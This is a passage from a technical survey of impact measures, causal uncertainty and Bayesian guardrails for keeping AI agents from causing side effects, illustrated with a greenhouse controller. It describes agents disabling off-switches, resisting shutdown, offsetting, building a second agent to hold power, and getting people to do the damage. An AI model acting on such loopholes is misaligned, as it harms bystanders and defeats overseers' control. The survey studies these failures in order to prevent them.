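### Putting side effects into the objective

The simplest way to give it a reason is to include the side effect in the reward, by making the reward growth plus w times the tap pressure. Pressing then gives 1 − w more reward than doing nothing. If w is 2, doing nothing is best and each press adds 1 to the regret. A regret bound of 500 over 10,000 rounds then means the neighbour loses at most 500 units of pressure. If w is 0.5, pressing is best and each round of doing nothing adds 0.5 to the regret. The same bound then allows at most 1,000 rounds of doing nothing, so the neighbour loses at least 9,000 units.

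The choice of penalty therefore matters more than the regret bound. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) avoids fixing the weights in advance by giving the agent several rewards. The agent knows the causal graph, which could include plant growth as one reward and the neighbour's tap as another. An action is Pareto-optimal if no other action, and no random mixture of other actions, is at least as good for every reward and better for at least one. The agent eliminates an action once the data show that some mixture beats it on every reward. Its Pareto regret, which counts only the use of actions that aren't Pareto-optimal, grows with the logarithm of T.

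In one experiment, doing nothing (the no-op) gives average rewards of (0.25, 0.25), and the two other actions give (0, 1) and (0.5, 0). Neither action beats the no-op on both rewards, but choosing the first a third of the time and the second otherwise averages (0.33, 0.33). The algorithm eliminated the no-op in all 50 runs, after about 12,900 rounds on average. A version that compared only single actions never eliminated it and had about twice the regret.

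This rule does little to protect the neighbour. The action that gives (0.5, 0) is Pareto-optimal, so an agent could take it in every round, leave the second reward at 0 and have no Pareto regret. The greenhouse button is also Pareto-optimal if the only alternative is the no-op, since pressing it is better for growth and worse for the tap. Adding more rewards makes it harder for one mixture to beat an action on all of them. If every variable in the world were a reward, almost every action might be Pareto-optimal, and low Pareto regret would be very weak evidence that an agent had avoided side effects.

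A constraint protects the neighbour better. Elahi and colleagues also give an algorithm that maximises a weighted sum of some rewards while keeping other rewards above set limits. The loss in each round is the shortfall in the objective or the total violation of the limits, whichever is larger. The expected total loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the expected average violation shrinks towards zero.

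The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. Suppose the controller has two actions and must maximise growth while keeping the tap pressure normal at least 90 per cent of the time. If growth and pressure each count as 0 or 1, the bound on the average loss is about 0.51 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.06 after a million. The algorithm may do much better, but the bound still allows the neighbour to have normal pressure only 39 per cent of the time over the first 10,000 rounds.

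The limits also apply only to averages. Suppose a press always gives growth but no water next door, while doing nothing gives water but no growth. A controller that must keep the water running half the time does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to press. This satisfies the constraint exactly, but the neighbour can't predict when there will be water. The algorithm also doesn't handle unknown targets, since it takes the graph as given and assumes that each action sets only the variables the agent chooses. Like the safe-region method for mobile networks, it protects only what somebody has listed.

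## How do impact measures turn estimated effects into a penalty?

The penalties and limits that protect the neighbour's tap in a causal bandit work only because somebody has listed the tap. Designers of impact measures want an agent to avoid side effects that nobody thought to list. For each action the agent receives

task reward − λ · d(s; s′)

where s is the state the action leads to, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d is a measure of the deviation between them, and the weight λ sets how much task reward each unit of deviation costs. Krakovna and colleagues rely on this weight to separate intended effects from side effects. A moderate penalty outweighs the few steps that an agent saves by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette.

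Suppose d adds up the absolute changes in soil moisture and tap pressure relative to the no-op. Pressing the greenhouse button then earns 1 for growth and has a deviation of 2 + 1 = 3, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 1/3. Two-thirds of the penalty is for wetting the soil, which harms nobody. Much of the research on impact measures is a search for a better s′ and a better d.

### Choosing the baseline

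The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a grid game in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the world differs from its starting state, so an agent penalized for this difference has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. They call this behavior interference.

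With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi either way, so the agent receives no penalty. But if the agent's task is to save a vase that will fall off the belt and break, it receives a penalty for every step in which the vase is intact, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The agent can reduce this penalty by saving the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

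The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the agent's previous state and assumes that it did nothing for one step. An agent that saves a vase is penalized once and then has no reason to break it afterward. But a single step is too short to reveal delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break regardless of what the agent does next, so comparing an action with inaction at the moment it lands shows no difference. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for many steps, and compares the result with doing nothing from the start. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) objects that a robot which jumps and then does nothing cannot plan its landing, and suggests simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

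Rollouts can also remove the incentive to prevent damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. They would prevent the bad kind of offsetting by continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task's result lasts.

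Lindner and colleagues think that continuing to reward an agent after it finishes its task, so that it doesn't offset the result, creates other problems. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may lead the agent to ignore other side effects, many tasks have no clear finish, and an agent that continues to earn reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose letting the agent undo any effect except those that its goal causes. But the agent needs a causal graph to tell these effects apart, and it may not have one.

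Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road did nothing, it would crash, so a measure that compares outcomes with doing nothing would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a safe policy, which experts might have to design. Krakovna and colleagues want the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent should be penalized only for what it causes. A safe-driving baseline would catch the spilled coffee, but someone would have to know what safe driving is before the agent could measure its impact.

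### Relative reachability

Suppose the greenhouse has a water tank that is full, half full or empty, and nobody can refill it. A press uses half a tank, and opening the drain empties it.

One way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It can't after either action, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1. Having pressed once, the agent might as well open the drain. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to distinguish such cases. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

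R(x; y) = the largest possible average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant states count for less. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the best chance of ever getting there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

From a full tank, the controller can reach all three levels. After a press, it can no longer reach "full", so with γ = 1 the deviation is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. After opening the drain, it can no longer reach "full" or "half full", so the deviation is 2/3.

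### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the agent receives

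task reward − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the tank example, let there be three auxiliary goals, each paying 1 for every round that begins with the tank at a particular level, and let γ be 0.9. Starting from a full tank, the values are:

| Goal | No-op | Press | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank full | 10 | 1 | 1 |
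| Tank half full | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Tank empty | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

The press changes these values by 9 + 0.9 + 0 = 9.9 in total, and opening the drain changes them by 9 + 8.1 + 0.9 = 18. Dividing each total by 26.2, the sum of the no-op column, gives penalties of 0.38 and 0.69 before the weight is applied.

The 0.9 for the press is a gain, since pressing brings the controller closer to a half-full tank. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch makes the agent better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also impede changes that people want. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline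 but penalises only negative effects.

Both measures give little or no penalty for harm that wears off. In the original greenhouse, one round's readings do not affect the next, so if the controller sorts its readings into categories, every state remains reachable after a press. With γ = 1, relative reachability then gives a penalty of 0, even though the neighbour loses a unit of pressure each time. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that AUP also penalises easily reversible actions only lightly.

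### The early experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures in their 2018 grid games, scoring unsafe behaviour as 0 and the best behaviour as 1. In one game, a box blocks the way, and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. Agents penalized only for making the baseline state unreachable scored 0 with every baseline, while agents using relative reachability or a version of AUP scored close to 1. In the sushi game, agents using those two measures scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so an impact measure with a badly chosen baseline can be worse than none.

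Turner and colleagues used five games. Four came from earlier work, and they created the fifth, the off-switch game. In the table, "yes" means the agent achieved the best outcome.

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of the corner | Avoids hitting a person | Leaves the off-switch working | Does not undo its own task | Lets a passing pallet continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
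| AUP without a model or rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

AUP and relative reachability also differed in their baselines and in whether they counted gains, so this comparison between them is not fair. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the design choices they made for AUP. They chose AUP's auxiliary rewards at random, normally using 30, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate game. They think this works because damage tends to hinder many goals at once, including ones the designer never considered.

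The 2020 experiments tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to their neighbours. The agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells and had a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration. Across four tasks, its side effects were 28 to about 75 per cent of those caused by the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It earned more task reward than the unpenalised algorithm on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. Raising λ made the agent more cautious, until it stopped moving.

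### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. The agent receives a bonus, proportional to

Σ_i F(i) · average of γ^max(N_i, N_i′)

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, N_i is the number of steps needed to reach it from the agent's current state, and N_i′ is the number needed from the baseline state. The bonus depends on the larger of N_i and N_i′, so the agent gains nothing by keeping a task possible that would be impossible by default, such as one involving the customer's sushi. In a world without chance events, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

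An exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference in the four games small enough to run it on. A neural-network approximation averaged 0.22 side effects per episode in the box game, compared with 1 for an agent without the bonus. In a harder game with three boxes, it averaged 1.04, compared with 3.

### What the agent has to know

None of these formulas mentions direct targets. Relative reachability depends on where the agent can get to after the action and after the no-op. The values in AUP satisfy

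Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_x P(x | s, a) V_i(x)

where R_i is the auxiliary reward, P(x | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state x, and V_i(x) is the most the agent could then earn. The agent can learn Q_i by trial and error without ever writing down P, let alone a causal graph. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise defines a side effect by comparing the probabilities of the next state under the action and the no-op, though only for parts of the world that a contract names.

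The two causal models of the spray therefore give the same transition probabilities for spraying and for doing nothing. But V_i measures the best the agent could do at goal i from then on, possibly using actions it has never tried. If one of those actions is the hose, and the effects of spraying carry over to later rounds, the two models can give different penalties for the spray.

The experiments supplied this knowledge in different ways:

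| Measure | What the agent needs | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, 2018 | Reachability between every pair of states, and the outcome of the no-op | Observed transitions, assuming no chance events; a perfect model for the no-op |
| AUP, 2019 | The value of the action and of the no-op for each auxiliary goal | Trial and error; a perfect model for rollouts |
| Future tasks, 2020 | The distance to possible goals from the current state and the baseline state | Trial and error; observed outcomes of the no-op |

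An error about what an action changes becomes an error in the penalty. If the controller's model says only that the button wets the soil, the controller will predict that the tank stays full after a press and calculate a penalty of 0 instead of 0.38. Learning from experience would correct this, but only after the controller had used some of the water. Errors can also add up across goals. In Turner and colleagues' proof that AUP's penalty converges, each goal adds the errors in two values, one for the action and one for the no-op. If every value is within 0.1 of the truth and there are 30 goals, the sum of differences can be wrong by as much as 6.

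The future-task agents assumed that a no-op would leave the world unchanged in any state where they had not yet tried it. This worked in the games, but a greenhouse controller that had never tried the no-op in the evening would wrongly predict steady water pressure while the neighbours ran their baths.

### Noise and missing sensors

A sum of absolute differences has a further problem, which affects even a controller with unbiased estimates. Suppose it has run 200 presses and 200 no-ops, so that each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.1, and it adds up the absolute estimates for 100 variables that the button doesn't affect. Positive and negative errors would cancel in an ordinary sum, but taking absolute values makes them all positive. With Gaussian errors, the average is

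100 · 0.1 · √(2/π) ≈ 8

although the true impact is 0. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be within about 1.2 of this figure.

A drop of 1 at the neighbour's tap adds only about 1 to this total. If the controller tests two buttons separately, one harmless and one that lowers the tap by 1, it will give the harmless button the higher penalty about one time in seven. The no-op's penalty is exactly 0 because its deviation from itself is 0, so noise always favours doing nothing. Lowering λ until the controller starts working again would reduce the penalty for real harm by the same factor. Cutting the false total from 8 to 1 would take 12,800 trials of each action instead of 200. Counting only losses halves the false total to 4.

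A variable without a sensor adds nothing to the penalty, however much it changes. If the neighbour's tap has no gauge, the controller will receive a penalty of about 8 for harmless noise, and cutting off the water will add nothing to it. Adding sensors reduces the number of missed effects but increases the penalty from noise. With 10,000 sensors on unaffected variables, that penalty would be about 800.

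One fix is to ignore small differences. If the controller counts an estimate only when it exceeds two standard errors, the false total falls from 8 to about 1.1, and with a threshold of three standard errors it falls to 0.09. A drop of 1 at one tap still counts almost in full. But if a press lowers the pressure at 100 taps by 0.1 each, the true total is 10, while the penalty under the higher threshold averages less than 0.8 because few of the estimates are large enough to count. An agent that maximises its reward would therefore have an incentive to cause many small harms instead of a few large ones.

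Squaring the estimates works better for widespread harm. On average, the square of an estimate exceeds the square of the true effect by the squared standard error, 0.01, so the controller can subtract 0.01 from each square. The sum is then 0 on average for a harmless button and 1 for the one that affects 100 taps, with a random error of roughly 0.2. However, a hundred drops of 0.1 now add only as much to the penalty as one drop of 1. Neither repair helps with the missing gauge.

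### Answering for other people's changes

Researchers call an agent clingy if it counts changes made by people or natural processes as its own impact and so tries to prevent them. The agent that takes the sushi off the belt is clingy because its starting-state baseline counts every change after the agent starts as the agent's impact.

An agent with a better baseline can still become clingy by mistake. Suppose the greenhouse controller has tried the no-op only in the morning, and evening baths lower the pressure by 1. It wrongly expects that the evening reading would be 0 without its presses, so when it finds −1, it attributes the drop to its presses and is penalised for the baths. Locking the neighbours' bathrooms, if it could, would reduce its penalty. Tossing a coin each evening to decide between pressing and doing nothing would correct the mistake.

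Changes that people make in response to the agent are harder to handle. Suppose the neighbour reacts to the low pressure by installing a pump, which lowers the pressure for the next street. A randomised comparison that lasts long enough will include the pump among the button's effects, because the neighbour wouldn't have installed it otherwise. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the controller isn't penalised for the pump, since by then the neighbour's decision is part of the default. Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline partly to allow for people's responses.

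Penalizing an agent for every human reaction to its actions gives it a reason to control people, but penalizing it for none lets it avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage. Better estimates can show that the pump was a consequence of the button, but not how responsible the controller should be for someone else's decision.

### Chaos, value and the weight

In a chaotic system, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. Suppose a press disturbs the air enough to make next month's rainfall a fresh draw from the same distribution, N(0, 1). Rainfall with and without the press would then differ by 1.13 on average, even though the press doesn't make any amount of rain more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent comparing single histories in this way will either do nothing or, with a lower λ, fail to distinguish such changes from serious harm. They recommend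 comparing probabilities instead, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein. The press would then count as having no impact on the rain. Naiff and Goel agree in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that only predictable impact should count.

Comparing probabilities can also miss harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where a person knocks over a vase on 10 per cent of visits. They want the agent not to interfere on those visits, and not to break the vase on the others. But an agent could protect the vase from the person and then break it itself on 10 per cent of visits, which would leave the probability of a broken vase unchanged. To rule this out, the agent would have to know what would have happened on each visit if it had not acted. They see no clear way to learn this without a simulator, and repeated trials alone cannot determine it.

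The size of a change is also a poor guide to its value. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen, and no value of λ corrects this. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people care about, but that brings back much of the work of listing side effects. Lindner and colleagues also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. This would help when the controller detects a large unexplained change, but it would never ask about a change it has no sensor to detect.

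*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. If none of the greenhouse controller's auxiliary goals depends on the neighbour's water, it can drain the neighbour's tank without a penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole: an agent penalized for becoming more powerful can build a second agent to hold the power, because the formula measures only what the first agent can do.

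Finally, designers have to choose the penalty weight, λ. They often start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be very narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead adjust the weight during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

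### Agents that see only part of the state

The standard formula for AUP assumes that the agent knows what state it is in. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts it to an agent that has only a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The penalty is

(1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|

where b is the agent's current belief, b′ is the belief it predicts after its action and any human reply, and u_1 to u_k are auxiliary scores between 0 and 1. One score might be whether the agent's off-switch still works.

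Suppose the only score is whether the neighbour has water, and the controller can't see the tap but assigns a probability of 0.9 to it running. If it also assigns a probability of 0.3 to a press cutting off the water, pressing the button lowers the probability that the neighbour has water to 0.9 · 0.7 = 0.63, and the penalty is 0.27. The controller is penalised for a possible harm that an ordinary sum over its sensors would miss. But if it is certain that the button affects only the soil, the penalty is 0 whatever the button actually does.

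Averaging can also hide a change that the agent is certain about. If the tap is equally likely to be on or off, and a press reverses it, the probability that the neighbour has water stays at 0.5 and the penalty is 0. Nayebi also defines inaction as leaving the world unchanged, so the controller would compare the tap before and after its action and be penalised for the effects of the evening baths.

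Nayebi's guarantee covers an agent with five objectives. In order of weight, they are deferring to humans, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, keeping the belief-based penalty low and doing the task. If the weights are far enough apart, the best policy in a single round is to propose an action and wait for approval, tell the truth and incur no impact penalty. For the last of these, the weights on impact and the task, α₄ and α₅, must satisfy

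α₄ · c > 2B · α₅

where B is the largest possible size of the task utility and c is a penalty size between 0 and 1. The smaller the impact that the designer wants to rule out, the larger α₄ has to be.

The agent may also learn its objectives imperfectly. If its total score is never wrong by more than ε_m, and its policy falls short of the best by at most ε_c, the chance that it acts without approval, lies or incurs an impact penalty is at most

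C · (ε_c + 4ε_m)

where C is the sum of the reciprocals of three safety margins, which the designer sets through the weights. With margins of 1 and errors of 0.01, this is 3 · 0.05 = 15 per cent.

The theorem for many rounds is much more restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes the four largest weights, where γ is how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. The margin for impact is at most α₄, and the four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so γ has to be below 1/9. This excludes an agent that plans ahead for a whole growing season. The bound on failure also contains a factor that grows like (1/γ)ᵀ over T rounds. For ten rounds and γ below 1/9, this factor is more than 400 million, so the bound is useless unless the errors are tiny.

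Even in a single round, the agent needs correct beliefs and a model of how its actions change the state. Nayebi expects that impact measures will need richer data to work for agents that use tools for hours at a time. The human's approval is a second safeguard, but if neither the controller nor the person approving its presses knows about the neighbour's tap, they can satisfy every condition of the single-round theorem and still lower the pressure there.

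## Can the agent bound an impact it cannot identify?

When the data fit several causal models, the agent can calculate the effect under each one and plan for all of them. In the second greenhouse, setting moisture to 2 would produce average growth of 2 under one model of the spray and 0 under the other. If one of the models is right, a cautious agent can prepare for the worse outcome.

### Listing the possible effects

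*Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2009) developed this idea for biologists who had measured gene activity but run no experiments. The biologists wanted to know which genes would change a bacterium's vitamin B2 production if knocked out. The method estimates the equivalence class of graphs, then calculates each gene's effect once for every graph in the class. It assumes linear rules, Gaussian noise, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, the effect of X on Y in each graph is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the parents of X, or 0 if Y is one of those parents.

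In the first greenhouse, moisture either has no parents, which gives a coefficient of 0.5, or has growth as its parent, which gives 0. The only possible effects of one unit of moisture on growth are therefore 0 and 0.5.

Only the parents of X matter, so the method doesn't have to list every graph. In one example from Maathuis and colleagues, three edges have unknown directions. Four of the eight ways to direct them fit the data, but these four graphs give X only three different parent sets. A faster version of the method checks the possible parent sets directly. It finds the same effects but doesn't count how many graphs give each one.

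Maathuis and colleagues rank genes by the smallest absolute effect in the list, because the true effect is at least that large. An agent that wants to avoid side effects needs the largest. Guo and Perković (2020) point out in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class* that sampling noise makes two calculations of the same effect give slightly different numbers, so the same effect can appear in the list more than once. They provide an algorithm that lists each effect once. For actions that set several variables at once, checking each variable's parents separately can add effects that no graph in the class supports, according to *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014). The bound is then looser but still valid.

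The agent could instead average the estimated effect over the graphs, but the average may be a value that no graph predicts. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) splits the uncertainty about an effect into the uncertainty within each graph and the disagreement between graphs. More data of the same kind reduces only the uncertainty within each graph.

All these lists assume that the agent knows which variable it will set. If it doesn't, it has to consider every combination of a graph and a set of targets. For an action it has tried, the data rule out many combinations. For a new hose they rule out very little, because the hose might draw on the neighbour's main and lower the tap pressure by any amount. The range of possible effects is unlimited unless the controller knows something else, such as that the pressure is only 5 units above empty and so can't fall by more than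 5. But that bound is the same for every unfamiliar device in the greenhouse, so it can't help the controller choose between them.

### Ranges when a common cause may be hidden

Statisticians call this approach partial identification. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) describes it as computing a range guaranteed to contain the quantity of interest when the assumptions are too weak to fix a single value. The range is usually wide when the assumptions are weak, but a complete causal graph can narrow it.

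Charles Manski's bounds from 1990 need almost no assumptions. Suppose the greenhouse controller inherits a log from an older controller that pressed the button in half of all rounds, for reasons nobody recorded. The neighbour's tap ran dry in 30 per cent of the rounds with a press and 10 per cent of those without. If the older controller had always pressed, the tap might have run dry in none or all of the other rounds, so the overall rate would have been between 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. By the same reasoning, the rate without any presses would have been between 0.05 and 0.55. The effect of pressing is therefore between

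0.15 − 0.55 = −0.40 and 0.65 − 0.05 = +0.60

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, so the log alone can never show whether the button does harm. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) cites later work by Balke and Pearl, who obtained tighter ranges with an instrument, something that influences whether the agent acts but has no other route to the outcome. Many such methods need an outcome with known limits, but the 2026 paper offers bounds for outcomes whose limits are not known.

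A range may be wide partly because there is too little data. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate this part of the width from the rest in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*. They compute the range of effects for every distribution that is statistically compatible with the records. Values that lie in all of these ranges will probably remain possible however much data is added, while more data may rule out values that lie in only some of them.

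If the log covers 400 rounds, each end of the range above is uncertain by about 0.05. The narrowest range consistent with this uncertainty runs from −0.35 to 0.55, and the widest from −0.45 to 0.65. Since even the narrowest includes both harm and benefit, the controller should stop relying on logs and either randomize its actions or install another sensor. Rahman and colleagues' method assumes that the agent knows the causal graph, including which variables may share a hidden cause.

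An agent that doesn't know the graph could combine the ranges from every possible graph, but *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) notes that this is hard with more than a few variables. The paper instead trains a neural network on artificial data from a very broad collection of causal models, so that with enough data the network's predictions cover the whole range. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) bounds effects in the intermediate case, where the agent has learned only an equivalence class of graphs that allows for hidden causes.

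### From possible models to probable ones

A worst case over every possible model gives a far-fetched model as much influence as a likely one. Mascaro and Castelletti's Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to each combination of graph and targets. *The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference* (2022) uses such probabilities to estimate effects, by sampling graphs and calculating what an intervention would do in each.

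*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses probabilities of this kind to bound the chance of harm. Each hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe and how likely each action is to cause harm. Data update its prior probability to a posterior probability. A program called a guardrail blocks any action whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold.

Their bounds rest on a result about the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent runs. To see why, let w be the current posterior of the true hypothesis, p*(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and p̄(z) the average probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is w · p*(z) / p̄(z). The expected value of its reciprocal is

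Σ_z p*(z) · p̄(z) / (w · p*(z)) = (1/w) · Σ_z p̄(z) ≤ 1/w

So the reciprocal doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Similarly, a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20.

The first bound, Proposition 4.3 in the paper, follows directly. With w_i for the posterior of hypothesis i and h_i for the chance of harm it predicts, the true chance of harm is at most

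(largest value of w_i · h_i) / (δ · prior of the true hypothesis)

### Three hypotheses about a button

Suppose the controller has three hypotheses about what a new button hits, and starts by giving them equal priors.

| What the button hits | Prior | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior · harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil only | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Soil and the neighbour's tap | 1/3 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
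| Soil and the water main | 1/3 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

The last column adds up to 0.0114, which is the chance of harm averaged over the posterior. With δ = 0.05, the bound is

0.0060 / (0.05 · 1/3) = 0.36

This is about thirty times the average. It is still lower than the 0.6 that the third hypothesis predicts, because that hypothesis's posterior has fallen below δ times its prior. If the hypothesis were true, the chance of that ever happening would be at most 5 per cent. A smaller δ gives more certainty but a higher bound. At δ = 0.03 the bound reaches 0.6, and below 0.018 it exceeds 1 and is useless.

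Proposition 4.5 gives a sharper bound by ignoring hypotheses that have become implausible. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps hypothesis n if

w_n ≥ α · (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

The bound is then the highest chance of harm that any remaining hypothesis predicts. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ throughout the run if α is below δ times the prior of the true hypothesis. In the example, the second hypothesis stays in the set if α is at most 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, and the third only if α is at most 0.01. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0167. Setting α to 0.016 excludes the water-main hypothesis and gives a bound of 0.05, while setting it to 0.01 includes that hypothesis and gives 0.6. Both values satisfy the theorem's condition, so a designer can change the bound by a factor of twelve without new evidence.

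The extra caution protects the neighbour if a less likely hypothesis is true. If the button does hit the tap, every press carries a 5 per cent risk, more than four times the average the controller would otherwise use. But the caution also makes the controller forgo presses that are probably worthwhile. If it uses the average, it keeps pressing as long as the harm would be less than 88 times the benefit of a press. If it uses the bound of 0.36, it stops once the harm would be about 3 times the benefit.

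Refusing to press also prevents the controller from learning. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with a bound above 0.1. Under Proposition 4.3, 22 presses without harm would bring the bound below that threshold, but the guardrail blocks the first one.

### Many hypotheses, and some that never separate

The second bound suits an agent that can't identify its model, because it doesn't require the hypotheses to predict different data. The two models of the spray predict the same readings with and without it, so those data leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. With a small enough α, both models stay in the set, and the guardrail evaluates the hose using whichever model predicts more harm. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution, but it requires the hypotheses to differ in their predictions and holds only after an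 unknown number of observations. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also doesn't produce such data.

Both bounds in the example depend on the prior of the true hypothesis, which the agent doesn't know unless all the priors are equal. Equal priors shrink as the number of hypotheses grows. Three variables allow 25 causal graphs and 8 sets of targets, or 200 pairs, so with δ = 0.05 the first bound divides by δ/200 = 0.00025. Ten variables allow more than 4 × 10²¹ pairs. Giving simple hypotheses higher priors helps only if the true hypothesis is simple.

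Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an "exploding bandit". The agent chose among ten options, each with ten features that were either present or absent. An option's average reward was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list, and the agent initially treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. If the reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the options with the highest average reward were also the most likely to cause an explosion. The team ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds for each setting.

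The guardrail based on Proposition 4.5 blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, which kept both deaths and rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and deaths were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem is little help in choosing among these intermediate values, because it requires α to be below about 0.00005 when there are 1,024 equally likely lists and δ = 0.05. At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the danger of most actions but usually underestimated it for those with a true risk of one half, which are the most important to block.

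*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes Bayesian caution part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for Scientist AI that compares the predicted odds of harm from an action with the odds if the system abstains (the no-op). The guardrail uses the posterior prediction instead of the worst plausible hypothesis.

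The 2026 theorem instead addresses the danger that training might produce a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It bounds the probability of this by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small. Their guarantee is relative to what the data support and excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data. A controller with no evidence about the neighbour's tap could satisfy the theorem and still drain it.

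### Adjusting the penalty after each result

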